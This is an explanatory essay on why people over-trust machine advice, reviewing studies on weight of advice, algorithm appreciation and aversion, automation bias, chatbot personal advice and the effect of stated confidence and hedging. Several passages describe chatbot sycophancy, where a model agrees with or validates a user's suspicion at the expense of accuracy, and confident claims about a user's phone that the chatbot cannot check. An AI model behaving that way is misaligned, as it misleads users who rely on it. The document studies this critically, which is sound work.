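# Why people over-trust what machines tell them about their own lives

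## How trust in advice is measured, and when it is too much

Over-trust in machine advice is the habit of believing what a machine says more firmly than its accuracy or access to the facts justifies. A chatbot can sound equally fluent and sure in two replies that deserve different levels of trust. When a user types in the prices from a restaurant bill and asks for the total, the chatbot has every figure it needs, and the user can redo the sum. Another user might mention a battery that drains quickly and a few odd text messages, and be told that someone is monitoring the phone. The chatbot has based that reply only on the user's description, without seeing the phone's software or network traffic, and the user may never find out whether it was right.

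Psychologists studied how far people follow advice well before chatbots existed, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have largely borrowed their method.

### The judge-advisor experiment

In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant (the "judge") answers a question alone, sees an advisor's answer, and then answers again. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, asked people how many faces were in photographs of crowds. After the first guess, participants saw a second figure, which the experimenters credited either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 other people, and then guessed again. Only the label differed between the groups, so the experimenters could attribute any difference in how far people changed their guesses to what they believed about the source.

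The usual measure of that movement is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between first answer and advice that the person covers:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 170 has moved 70 of the 100 points between their guess and the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.7. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they moved halfway towards it, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

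The method of calculation can change the measured weight on advice a good deal. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a single line fitted through all the rounds gives a weight of 0.65 on a company's AI adviser and 0.55 on a personal one. Averaging the ratios within each participant, and then across participants, gives 0.38 and 0.41, which reverses the order of the two advisers. Rounds with a wide gap between first answer and advice count for more in the fitted line, while the average drops rounds with very small gaps and limits every ratio to between 0 and 1. This limit gives a person who moves away from the advice the same score as a person who ignores it.

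When a question has a yes-or-no answer, people can't move partway toward the machine's answer, so researchers often use the switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people drop their first answer for the machine's.

### When a high weight is right

A weight of 0.8 sounds credulous. Whether it is depends on how good the adviser is compared with the person.

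Suppose a person's estimates scatter around the truth with a typical error (a standard deviation) of 20, and the adviser's with a typical error of 10. Neither leans high or low on average, and the two sets of errors are unrelated. If the person puts weight *w* on the advice, the variance of the final error, which is the square of its typical size, comes to (1 − *w*)² × 20² + *w*² × 10². The weight that makes this as small as possible is

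best weight on advice = own error variance ÷ (own error variance + adviser's error variance)

which here is 400 ÷ (400 + 100), or 0.8. The blended answer has a typical error of about 9, slightly better than the adviser alone. Now give the adviser a typical error of 40. The best weight falls to 400 ÷ (400 + 1,600), or 0.2. A person who kept the weight at 0.8 would finish with a typical error of about 32, having started with 20.

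The formula assumes that the user's errors and the adviser's are independent, which is doubtful for chatbots. A reply that draws mostly on what the user has just typed will tend to repeat the user's mistakes. In the extreme case, where the adviser returns the user's first guess, the two errors are identical and no weight given to the advice can improve the estimate.

When judge and adviser are equally good, the best weight to give the advice is 0.5, and most experimenters use that as their benchmark. People usually give advice less weight than that. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found a mean weight of 0.39. The same happens with advice from machines. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 46 people judged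 the direction of moving dots with advice from seven artificial advisers that were, on average, about as accurate as the participants. They gave the advice a weight of 0.36. A second group, told in advance how accurate each adviser was, showed largely the same pattern.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) shows why the raw weight can mislead. In the experiment, 89 participants estimated the balance of blue and orange in a display, received a recommendation they would have assumed came from the computer, and learned the true answer after every round. At first the recommendations were off by 0.75 percentage points on average, against 3.06 for the participants' own first answers. Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.57, which was far too little, since the formula gives about 0.95. Their final answers were off by 1.58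 points, about twice the error they would have had by copying the machine. Then the experimenters made the recommendations worse, until they were off by 5 points. The weight fell to 0.32, but the formula gives a little under 0.3, so participants were if anything trusting the machine slightly too much, even though they gave its advice less weight than before.

In the evidence Bailey and colleagues collected, the weight people gave to advice depended mainly on what they heard about the adviser. Participants moved 48% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested high quality, 37% towards those with neutral descriptions, and 32% towards those whose descriptions suggested low quality. A good description is easy to supply, even for a bad adviser. Bailey and colleagues also conclude that perceived accuracy matters but actual accuracy does not. This conclusion is less secure, because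 they could establish the advice's actual accuracy for only 35% of their results and left it out of the joint analysis.

### Too much, too little, and how to tell

*Over-reliance* means following advice that is wrong, or giving advice more weight than its accuracy justifies. *Under-reliance* is the opposite failure, rejecting advice that is right or giving it too little weight. *Appropriate reliance* means using advice as far as its accuracy warrants, which in practice requires telling good advice from bad. For yes-or-no decisions, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases where person and machine start out in disagreement into four outcomes, given here with the last one under its more common name:

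| First answer | Machine's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Switches to wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Stays right | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Stays wrong | Under-reliance |

The conventional measure counts over-reliance whenever a person had the right answer but followed the machine's wrong one. This is easy to score, but it judges people with hindsight. Suppose a machine is right nine times in ten, a person is right six times in ten, and the person can't tell which pieces of advice are bad. The person's best policy is to follow the machine every time, but doing so will sometimes be counted as over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this scoring produces contradictions. Teams of people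 and machines often do worse than the machine alone, which suggests that the people followed it too little, yet the conventional measure attributes most of the loss to people accepting its wrong answers.

Guo and colleagues instead measure how often a person sides with the machine when the two disagree, and compare that rate with the rate of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. A higher rate than the ideal is over-reliance and a lower one is under-reliance. They also distinguish "reliance loss", which comes from following the machine too often or too seldom overall, from "discrimination loss", which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. A user who accepts a chatbot's verdict about the phone as readily as its arithmetic may follow it at a sensible overall rate and still have a large discrimination loss.

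All these measures fail when the person and the machine agree from the start. Nobody switches answers, and the weight of advice can't be calculated because its denominator is zero, so experimenters discard the case. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found disagreement over how to classify a person who is wrong, receives wrong advice and stays wrong. Ten studies used a scheme that counts this as over-reliance, and ten used one that leaves it unclassified. This gap matters a great deal for beliefs about surveillance, because a user who already half suspects that someone is watching, and whose chatbot agrees, has changed no answer. The user may have become more or less sure, but an experimenter can detect that only by asking for confidence before and after the advice.

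Chatbots make such cases more common through *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic chatbot's advice will often match the user's first answer.

*Calibration* is the match between confidence, or trust, and accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain. The same test applies to a machine's *stated confidence*, which is how sure it sounds in words or numbers, and to a user's belief about how often a machine is right. The first group of participants in the moving-dots experiment estimated their advisers' accuracy at 56% when it was 45%, and their own at 55% when it was 46%. They overestimated both by about the same amount, so on average they were still right that they and their advisers were about equally accurate.

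People also weigh advice differently just because it comes from a machine. *Algorithm appreciation* is giving the same advice more weight when they are told it comes from an algorithm rather than from people, as Bogert and colleagues found with their crowd photographs. *Algorithm aversion* is giving an algorithm less weight than its accuracy deserves, often after seeing it make a mistake. Appreciation is not always an error. In the first two crowd-counting experiments, the advice was always correct, and people who relied on it more made better estimates.

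### Trust and reliance

So far "trust" has referred to what people do. Strictly, trust is an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help when the outcome is uncertain. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, that is, whether the person takes the advice.

How much people say they trust advice often doesn't match how much they rely on it. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, one group relied more on an automated aid as it became more reliable, and another relied less as it became less reliable, but neither group's trust ratings changed. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning. Where trust does predict reliance, the type of trust seems to matter. In *Personalized to Persuade*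 (2026), between 38% and 44% of participants switched their decision from approval to rejection after talking with a chatbot. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted how much participants relied on it, and the link was modest.

Real conversations give limited evidence of how much people trust advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that chat records show what users type next, but mostly not what they privately believe or later decide. For example, a user who writes "I knew it" may do nothing about it, while another may change the locks without ever replying.

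### Unearned authority

Ordinary over-reliance concerns a particular piece of advice. *Unearned authority* is broader and means believing a source more than its track record and access to the facts justify. According to research reviewed by Zonca and colleagues, people do partly consider an adviser's past accuracy and whether the adviser has the relevant information, among other things.

An adviser's track record is separate from what the adviser knows about the case at hand. A radiologist may have made excellent diagnoses for thirty years, but if a patient phones and describes a pain without sending the scan, that record gives the patient very little reason to trust the radiologist's opinion on whether there is a fracture. The radiologist can still say which injuries are common and which signs are worrying.

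A chatbot asked about the user's phone is in much the same position, unless it has tools to inspect the device. It can supply general knowledge, such as how spyware usually gets onto phones, or how strongly a draining battery suggests that a phone is being monitored. The strength of that evidence is given by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the symptom is if the phone is being monitored than if it is not. The statement that someone is monitoring this particular phone is an *unverifiable personal claim*, a statement about the user's own situation that the chatbot cannot check.

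For a claim about something like who has been tampering with a user's phone, a chatbot's access to the relevant facts matters more than its track record, partly because it earned that record on other kinds of questions. A user who has watched it get sums, recipes and tax rules right has good grounds for trusting it on those subjects, where the relevant facts were in the user's message or in the system's training material. Neither source shows who has been tampering with the phone. The chatbot also can't easily build up a separate record on such questions, because that would take *ground-truth feedback*, which means learning from some other source whether the advice was right.

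Suppose a user thinks there is a 5% chance that someone is monitoring their phone. The chatbot's reply implies a 95% chance, and the user ends up at 50%. The user has given the reply a weight of 0.5, which in a laboratory would look like a sensible compromise between two equally good judges. But if the reply contains no information beyond the user's own description, it deserves zero weight.

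## How the task affects trust in algorithmic advice

People give a machine's advice more weight on some subjects than on others. Simple statistical formulas had been predicting more accurately than human experts since the 1950s, but many of the experts refused to believe it, so for decades psychologists expected people to resist algorithmic advice on almost every subject. Some later experiments found that people avoided algorithms, while others found that people preferred them. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks and in what participants had already seen the algorithm do.

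### The same advice under two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both labels were true in the first three experiments, because the advice was an average of earlier participants' guesses, and averaging is a simple algorithm.

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and guessed again. Those who thought an algorithm had produced the estimate moved their guesses further towards it, and their confidence rose by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 4 or 5 points for those who thought it came from people.

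The next two experiments used tasks that seem to depend more on taste. Participants either forecast where ten songs would rank in the American pop chart or, in a matchmaking task, predicted how a stranger called Julia or Mike would rate a possible date's looks, sense of humour and company at dinner. In both experiments, participants gave advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, many of them recruited through a mailing list for specialists in judgement and decision-making, to predict the matchmaking result. On average, the researchers expected the algorithm label to reduce the weight participants gave the advice.

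| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, algorithm label | Weight of advice, human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| How heavy a man is | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song rankings | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| How heavy a man is, repeated with students | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A visual estimate, with details of how each adviser worked | 671 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

A further 52 students in the repeated experiment could choose their adviser, and 75% chose the algorithm over another participant.

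None of the weights in the table is too high. In the last experiment, participants knew that the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people, while the human adviser was one person picked at random. Logg and colleagues put the right weight at 1 for the algorithm and 0.5 for the person. Participants fell short of these weights by about 0.66 and 0.26, so although they gave the algorithm more weight than the person, they under-relied on it more.

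People's preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. In another experiment, 403 people estimated how a US state ranked by number of departing airline passengers, after choosing whose estimate would decide their bonus. Among those choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves. Both groups had about the same confidence in the algorithm, but participants rated their own estimates above a stranger's.

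In the last of the main experiments, Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 American national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. Both groups guessed a man's weight and forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or from people. The online participants' forecasts were more accurate than the professionals' when the advice was attributed to an algorithm, and about as accurate when it was attributed to people. Discounting the advice seems to have made the professionals less accurate, though the evidence is only three forecasts. In one of them, about sanctions in response to a cyber attack, the advice put the probability at 12% and the event happened, so ignoring the advice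 would have helped.

### After the machine makes a mistake

Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed how seeing such mistakes affects people's willingness to rely on an algorithm. In their first study, 361 participants played a university admissions officer and used business students' application details to forecast how well the students had done. One group first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, a second saw how a statistical model had done on 15 students, a third saw both sets of results, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students.

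The model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. But the model was far from perfect, and seeing its errors lowered people's confidence in it. Those who had skipped the practice rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 for those who had watched only the model. Participants who had seen only their own, larger errors did not become significantly less confident in themselves.

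Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when participants predicted airline passenger numbers, a task on which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and when participants chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's. Across the five studies, 83% of participants who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model do better. As a group, the participants who saw both were still less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform.

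Logg and colleagues point out that participants in *Algorithm Aversion* who had seen no results either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent, although later writers often cite the paper as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. The two papers are compatible because people start out fairly willing to use an algorithm and turn against it when they see it err. A user whose chatbot makes claims that nobody can check may never see it err, and so may never turn against it.

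### Personal questions

Other research found that people can resist algorithmic advice even before they see the algorithm make a mistake. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) reports six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. People trusted algorithms more with objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, than with subjective ones, which seem to call for opinion or intuition. In one experiment, the researchers ran advertisements for financial and dating advice, some offering a human adviser and others an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8% of viewers clicked on the human version and 1.6% on the algorithmic one, which the researchers treat as no real difference. For dating advice, 2.1% clicked on the human version and 0.5% on the algorithmic one.

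Whether a task seems objective depends partly on how it is described. Castelo and colleagues gave people an algorithm's forecast of a stock index, telling some that share prices follow numerical indicators and others that feelings drive them. Reliance on the forecast was 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. According to *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Boston University's summary of the research, an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice also drew more clicks when it said that quantifiable data was the best way to choose a partner.

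Longoni and Bonezzi (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, attribute much of patients' reluctance to use medical AI to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will treat them as an average case and miss what is particular about them. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted more. The resistance disappeared when the care was described as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

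Critics who re-examined the data noted that people preferred the AI once they knew it outperformed the human. Longoni and Bonezzi (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that they had never claimed people always refuse medical AI. They described resistance as one consideration that people weigh against others, such as cost and performance.

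Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, add that patients see the algorithm as a black box but wrongly believe they understand how doctors decide. A chatbot will explain its answers in plain sentences to anyone who asks, which may stop it from feeling like a black box, whether or not the explanation describes how it reached its answer.

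Studies of dating advice conflict. People preferred the algorithm in Logg's matchmaking experiment but avoided it in Castelo's advertisements. Castelo and colleagues suggest this is because Logg's participants were judging for other people, according to Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* (2020). Longoni and Bonezzi's finding that resistance to medical algorithms disappears when the patient is someone else supports this explanation.

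The two experiments also offered different alternatives to the algorithm. Logg's matchmakers had to produce a number, and the human advice was the average guess of 48 strangers. A person who clicks on an advertisement for dating advice is choosing who to talk to about their own love life, and may want sympathy as much as accuracy. Low interest in an algorithmic dating service is therefore weak evidence that people would disbelieve an algorithm's answer once they had it.

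The question of whether someone is monitoring a user's phone is personal, and may involve a former partner or a relative. It also sounds technical, like something a machine could settle by looking at the data. If users see it as a technical question, Castelo's results suggest that they will trust a machine's answer more readily than its opinion of the former partner.

### Hard questions

People also rely more on advice when they find a question hard. In the crowd-counting experiments of Bogert and colleagues, participants gave other people's average guess about 0.13 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones. The increase was about 0.04 larger for advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. In the second experiment, where each participant received both kinds of advice, participants preferred the algorithm's advice on hard photographs, but the label made no significant difference on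 easy ones.

The extra effect for algorithms is small but was nearly the same size in all three experiments. It also conflicts with some earlier work. In Logg's first experiment, for example, people who found the man's weight harder to judge did not rely more on either source.

In the third crowd-counting experiment, half the advised figures were twice the true number. Participants gave these less weight than the correct figures, by 0.11 when they thought the advice came from a crowd and by more than 0.14 when they thought it came from an algorithm. So people can discount implausible advice from a machine, at least when they can see from the photograph that the number is far too high.

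### Automation bias and the machine heuristic

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust the output of automated systems too much. Researchers usually distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a user who replaces a phone because of a chatbot's false warning that it was compromised makes an error of commission, while a user who ignores real signs of spyware because the chatbot's answer left them out makes an error of omission.

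Automation bias, unlike algorithm appreciation, does not require a human adviser for comparison. People rely on the machine's output instead of checking for themselves. AlgorithmWatch's *AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters* argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, probably amplify the bias because they are good at changing people's beliefs. This is a plausible inference from research on persuasion, not a measurement of how much users check.

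One possible reason for such trust is the *machine heuristic*, a mental shortcut in which people assume that what machines produce is objective because machines have no feelings or motives of their own. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define an algorithm, the most common kind of answer, at 42%, described mathematics, an equation or a calculation. People who think of algorithms this way would reasonably trust one to count faces. But the same view can also lower trust. Castelo and colleagues found that people credit machines with logic but not with emotion or intuition, and therefore doubt them on subjects such as romance.

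Chatbots don't fit this pattern well, because they write fluently about feelings, which may weaken people's doubts about using machines for personal matters. In Castelo's stock-index experiment, some participants first read that algorithms could create art and music and understand emotions. For these participants, describing the forecast as a matter of feeling no longer significantly affected how much they relied on it. A chatbot's answer also lacks the independence of a calculation, because sycophancy can tilt it towards the user's version of events. A user who assumes the answer is objective because a machine wrote it may be mistaking a repetition of their own suspicion for confirmation.

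### Personal advice from chatbots

Most of the research on resistance to algorithmic advice predates chatbots, and newer studies find less resistance. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had participants evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions and varied what they were told about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. The study found no evidence of aversion to algorithms, but this may not apply to advice about a person's health or marriage, since the questions were about economics.

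The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, studied personal advice in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 2,302 people in Britain. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, then a popular OpenAI model, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

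The topic of conversation made only a modest difference to whether participants said they had followed the advice. The rate was 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers, and only the gap between health and careers was statistically significant. Health and relationships both had higher rates than careers, although earlier studies had found resistance to algorithmic advice in those two areas. Giving the chatbot the participant's personal details raised the overall rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, which fits with Longoni and Bonezzi's finding that people stop resisting medical AI when its care seems personalised.

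Luettgau and colleagues had no group that received advice from a human, so their trial can't show whether people prefer a chatbot's advice to a person's. The rates are also self-reported, and 59.5% of the control group said they had followed advice from a chat about hobbies. Some of the 75.6% probably reflects a general willingness to try a suggestion, or to tell a researcher they had tried it. Still, most participants reported acting on a chatbot's personal advice, despite any remaining resistance to it.

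Luettgau and colleagues found it more worrying that people did not become more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% said they had followed advice even when it was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming, and 62% did so when the problem was very severe. The researchers did not score the advice's accuracy, so the trial can't show whether this was over-reliance. A filter also removed potentially harmful replies before participants saw them, but only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages contained potentially harmful advice.

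*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest study so far of the public using language models for medical decisions. The chatbots tended to give inaccurate and inconsistent information, and helped people less than search engines did. Together with the UK trial, this suggests that people may follow chatbots' health advice more readily than its quality warrants, though no single experiment here measured both how good the advice was and how readily people followed it.

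Advice about what to do can also be easier to check than a claim about what is happening. If a chatbot tells someone to speak to their manager, they can consider whether that is sensible, try it and see how the manager reacts. If it says that the manager is secretly reading their messages, they have much less to go on. The reasons given for advice about what to do also seem to matter. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people adopted an AI's moral advice less often when it came with bad reasons. In the paper's own study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Changes in how competent and useful the chatbot seemed came mainly from repeated use, and much less from personalisation. Trust after a single 20-minute conversation may therefore be a poor guide to trust after months.

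*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) included the human comparison that the UK trial lacked. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity after a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, a chat with another participant, or no chat. They rated the chatbot nearly a full standard deviation higher than the human advisers on both rationality and trustworthiness. They also noticed that the chatbot agreed with them more. If they were applying the machine heuristic, noticing this did not stop them. Both human and AI advisers seemed less manipulative to participants who found them more agreeable.

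This higher trust did not change what people did with the money. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, differences small enough to be chance. One reason may be that when the chatbot and the human advisers named an amount, they recommended almost the same one, about £36 on average. When Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the decision without a participant, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, however, its advice had moved towards what participants were already inclined to do. People can rate such advice as highly trustworthy even when it adds little to what they already thought.

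However, people do not always pick the adviser that endorses their preferred decision. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a work presentation. For a participant who put caring for others above achievement, one adviser recommended the party because being there shows care, and another recommended it because it would be good for the participant's reputation. The third recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

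Participants said which adviser they would consult on a similar decision. In 40% of cases they chose the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, in 31% the one that matched both their values and their decision, and in 29% the one that matched only their decision. Park and colleagues inferred the preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the supposedly opposing advice. Even so, the result suggests that a chatbot can appeal to people by reasoning from what they care about, without endorsing the choice those values seem to favour.

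Participants refused help more often when the AI would do more than advise. For a set of new tasks, they refused all three advisers in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. A chatbot that interprets a user's account of a draining battery and some odd text messages is only being consulted, the role participants refused least often.

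## How stated confidence changes what people believe

A user who asks a chatbot about a draining battery gets an opinion and an impression of how sure the chatbot is. People consider how sure a speaker seems when they listen to one another, and this is often sensible. Whether they should do the same with a chatbot depends on why it works between people.

### Why people believe confident speakers

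Psychologists use the term *confidence heuristic* for the habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge. In theory, people who know the answer tend to sound surer, and listeners find them more convincing as a result. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested this on pairs of people who earned money by identifying the same target after talking it over. Only one member of each pair had good information. The heuristic held for faces, and the effect was much larger for geometric shapes.

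*Confused about who to believe when information clashes*, an article in The Conversation about these experiments, explains that the heuristic leads people to the right answers if they express confidence in proportion to how sure they are and are swayed in proportion to the confidence they hear. Pulford's pairs had no reason to bluff, because both members gained from getting the answer right.

People sometimes bluff, but the consequences of being wrong restrain them. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, suggest that speakers commit themselves to a claim by stating it confidently. The more confidently they state it, the more they stand to lose if it proves unreliable, which gives listeners a reason to accept it. A colleague who announces that the boss is definitely reading everyone's emails will look foolish if the boss isn't, and so risks much more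 than one who only wonders about it.

Listeners can also correct for misplaced confidence, but only once they learn how accurate the speaker is or how strong the evidence was. When people learn that a witness's confidence doesn't track accuracy, they stop relying on it. They may even lose trust in a confident speaker who turns out to be right, if they learn that the speaker had only weak evidence.

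### What changes when the speaker is a chatbot

A chatbot's reputation with a user doesn't suffer if the user never finds out that it was wrong. Its developer has a reputation to protect, but that is a reason to improve accuracy in general, and gives the developer little reason to make sure a single remark about one person's phone is right. Some users still imagine that the chatbot itself has something at stake. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), researchers asked participants why an AI system had expressed uncertainty. One participant suggested that the system was trying to protect its credibility, and another that it wanted to avoid responsibility if it was wrong.

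A chatbot's confidence could still be a useful guide if it rose and fell with the chance of being right. To test this, researchers have to separate three quantities. A language model assigns probabilities to the words it might write next, and researchers can use these to calculate the model's *internal probability* that an answer is right. The *stated confidence* is how sure the answer's wording sounds. The *inferred confidence* is the reader's own estimate of how likely the answer is to be right.

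*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared internal probability with inferred confidence for three models that are now old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia. For the exam questions, the researchers took internal probability from the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D. For the trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". To measure inferred confidence, they showed participants only the question, the answer and the model's explanation, and asked them to estimate the chance that the answer was right.

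To score these estimates, Steyvers and colleagues grouped answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If someone gives ten answers a 90% chance of being right and six are right, the error is 30 percentage points. The overall calibration error is the average across the groups, weighted by the number of answers in each:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in group × |average confidence − accuracy|)

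People's estimates had a much larger error than the models' internal probabilities, a difference the researchers call the *calibration gap*. On the exam questions, the gap arose mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, people's calibration error was about 29 percentage points, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject.

People were also poor at telling which answers were wrong. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, people were more confident in the right one only 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probability was higher for the right answer about 75% of the time for the two exam models and 78% for the trivia model. So the internal probabilities contained information about the models' reliability that their explanations did not convey.

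Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Developers train models partly on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Once a model has given an answer, it may also produce whatever text best supports that answer. They did not test either explanation in their experiments.

In further experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) made people more confident than short ones (34 words), and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra length did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, six paragraphs about spyware may convince a user more than one sentence would, even though the chatbot has no more information about the phone.

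Explanations can help when readers can check them. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave students logic questions from an American law-school entrance test, along with AI answers, 60% of which were correct. Students who also saw the AI's explanations got 72.5% of the questions right and corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 48.5% and 27.5% for students who saw only the answers. But in an experiment with visual puzzles, adding an explanation raised students' confidence and barely changed their accuracy.

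The two experiments used different models and tasks, so Cohen and colleagues can't say exactly why explanations helped in one and not the other. One plausible reason is that a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, while an explanation of why someone must be monitoring a phone depends on facts that neither the user nor the chatbot has.

### Hedged answers

Steyvers and colleagues also examined what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal probability. From their existing data, they selected the responses that said "I am not sure" when the model gave its answer a low probability and "I am sure" when it gave a high one. For these responses, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because they rarely knew enough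 to replace an answer they doubted.

This approach is also limited for unverifiable personal claims. Researchers have tested internal probabilities on questions with known answers, about subjects a model could have learned from its training data. A model can also produce a probability that someone is monitoring a particular phone, but that number would probably reflect how such stories usually go in its training text.

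The phrase that introduces an answer can greatly change how often people rely on it. In a simulated trivia task reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% with "I would answer it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The smaller differences are less trustworthy. "I'm fairly sure" scored 68% and "I'm pretty sure" 52%, although the two phrases mean much the same. All the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests that each is based on only about 25 judgements.

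The effect was smaller when people could look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Most saw answers from an AI system, and half of those answers were wrong. For two groups, half the AI's answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for the other (such as "It's unclear, but it seems").

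| What participants saw | Gave the AI's answer | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no hedging | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

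First-person hedging reduced agreement and improved accuracy, and people did no worse on the questions the AI got right. Impersonal hedging had smaller effects, which could have been due to chance. The researchers conclude that first-person hedging works better, but the evidence is mixed, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. Within the impersonal group, people agreed with 70.9% of hedged answers and 84.7% of unhedged ones, a bigger gap than in the first-person group (73.4% and 79.5%).

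The researchers also placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The benefit must therefore have come from people being more cautious in general, which is easier when half the answers are wrong. Even with first-person hedges, people who saw a wrong AI answer did much worse than people who saw no AI answer.

Hedging may also lose companies users. People who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness to use the system in future at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 among those who saw no hedges. Microsoft still suggests such phrases in its design guidance, including numerical ones such as "I am 60% confident that…", but warns that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire.

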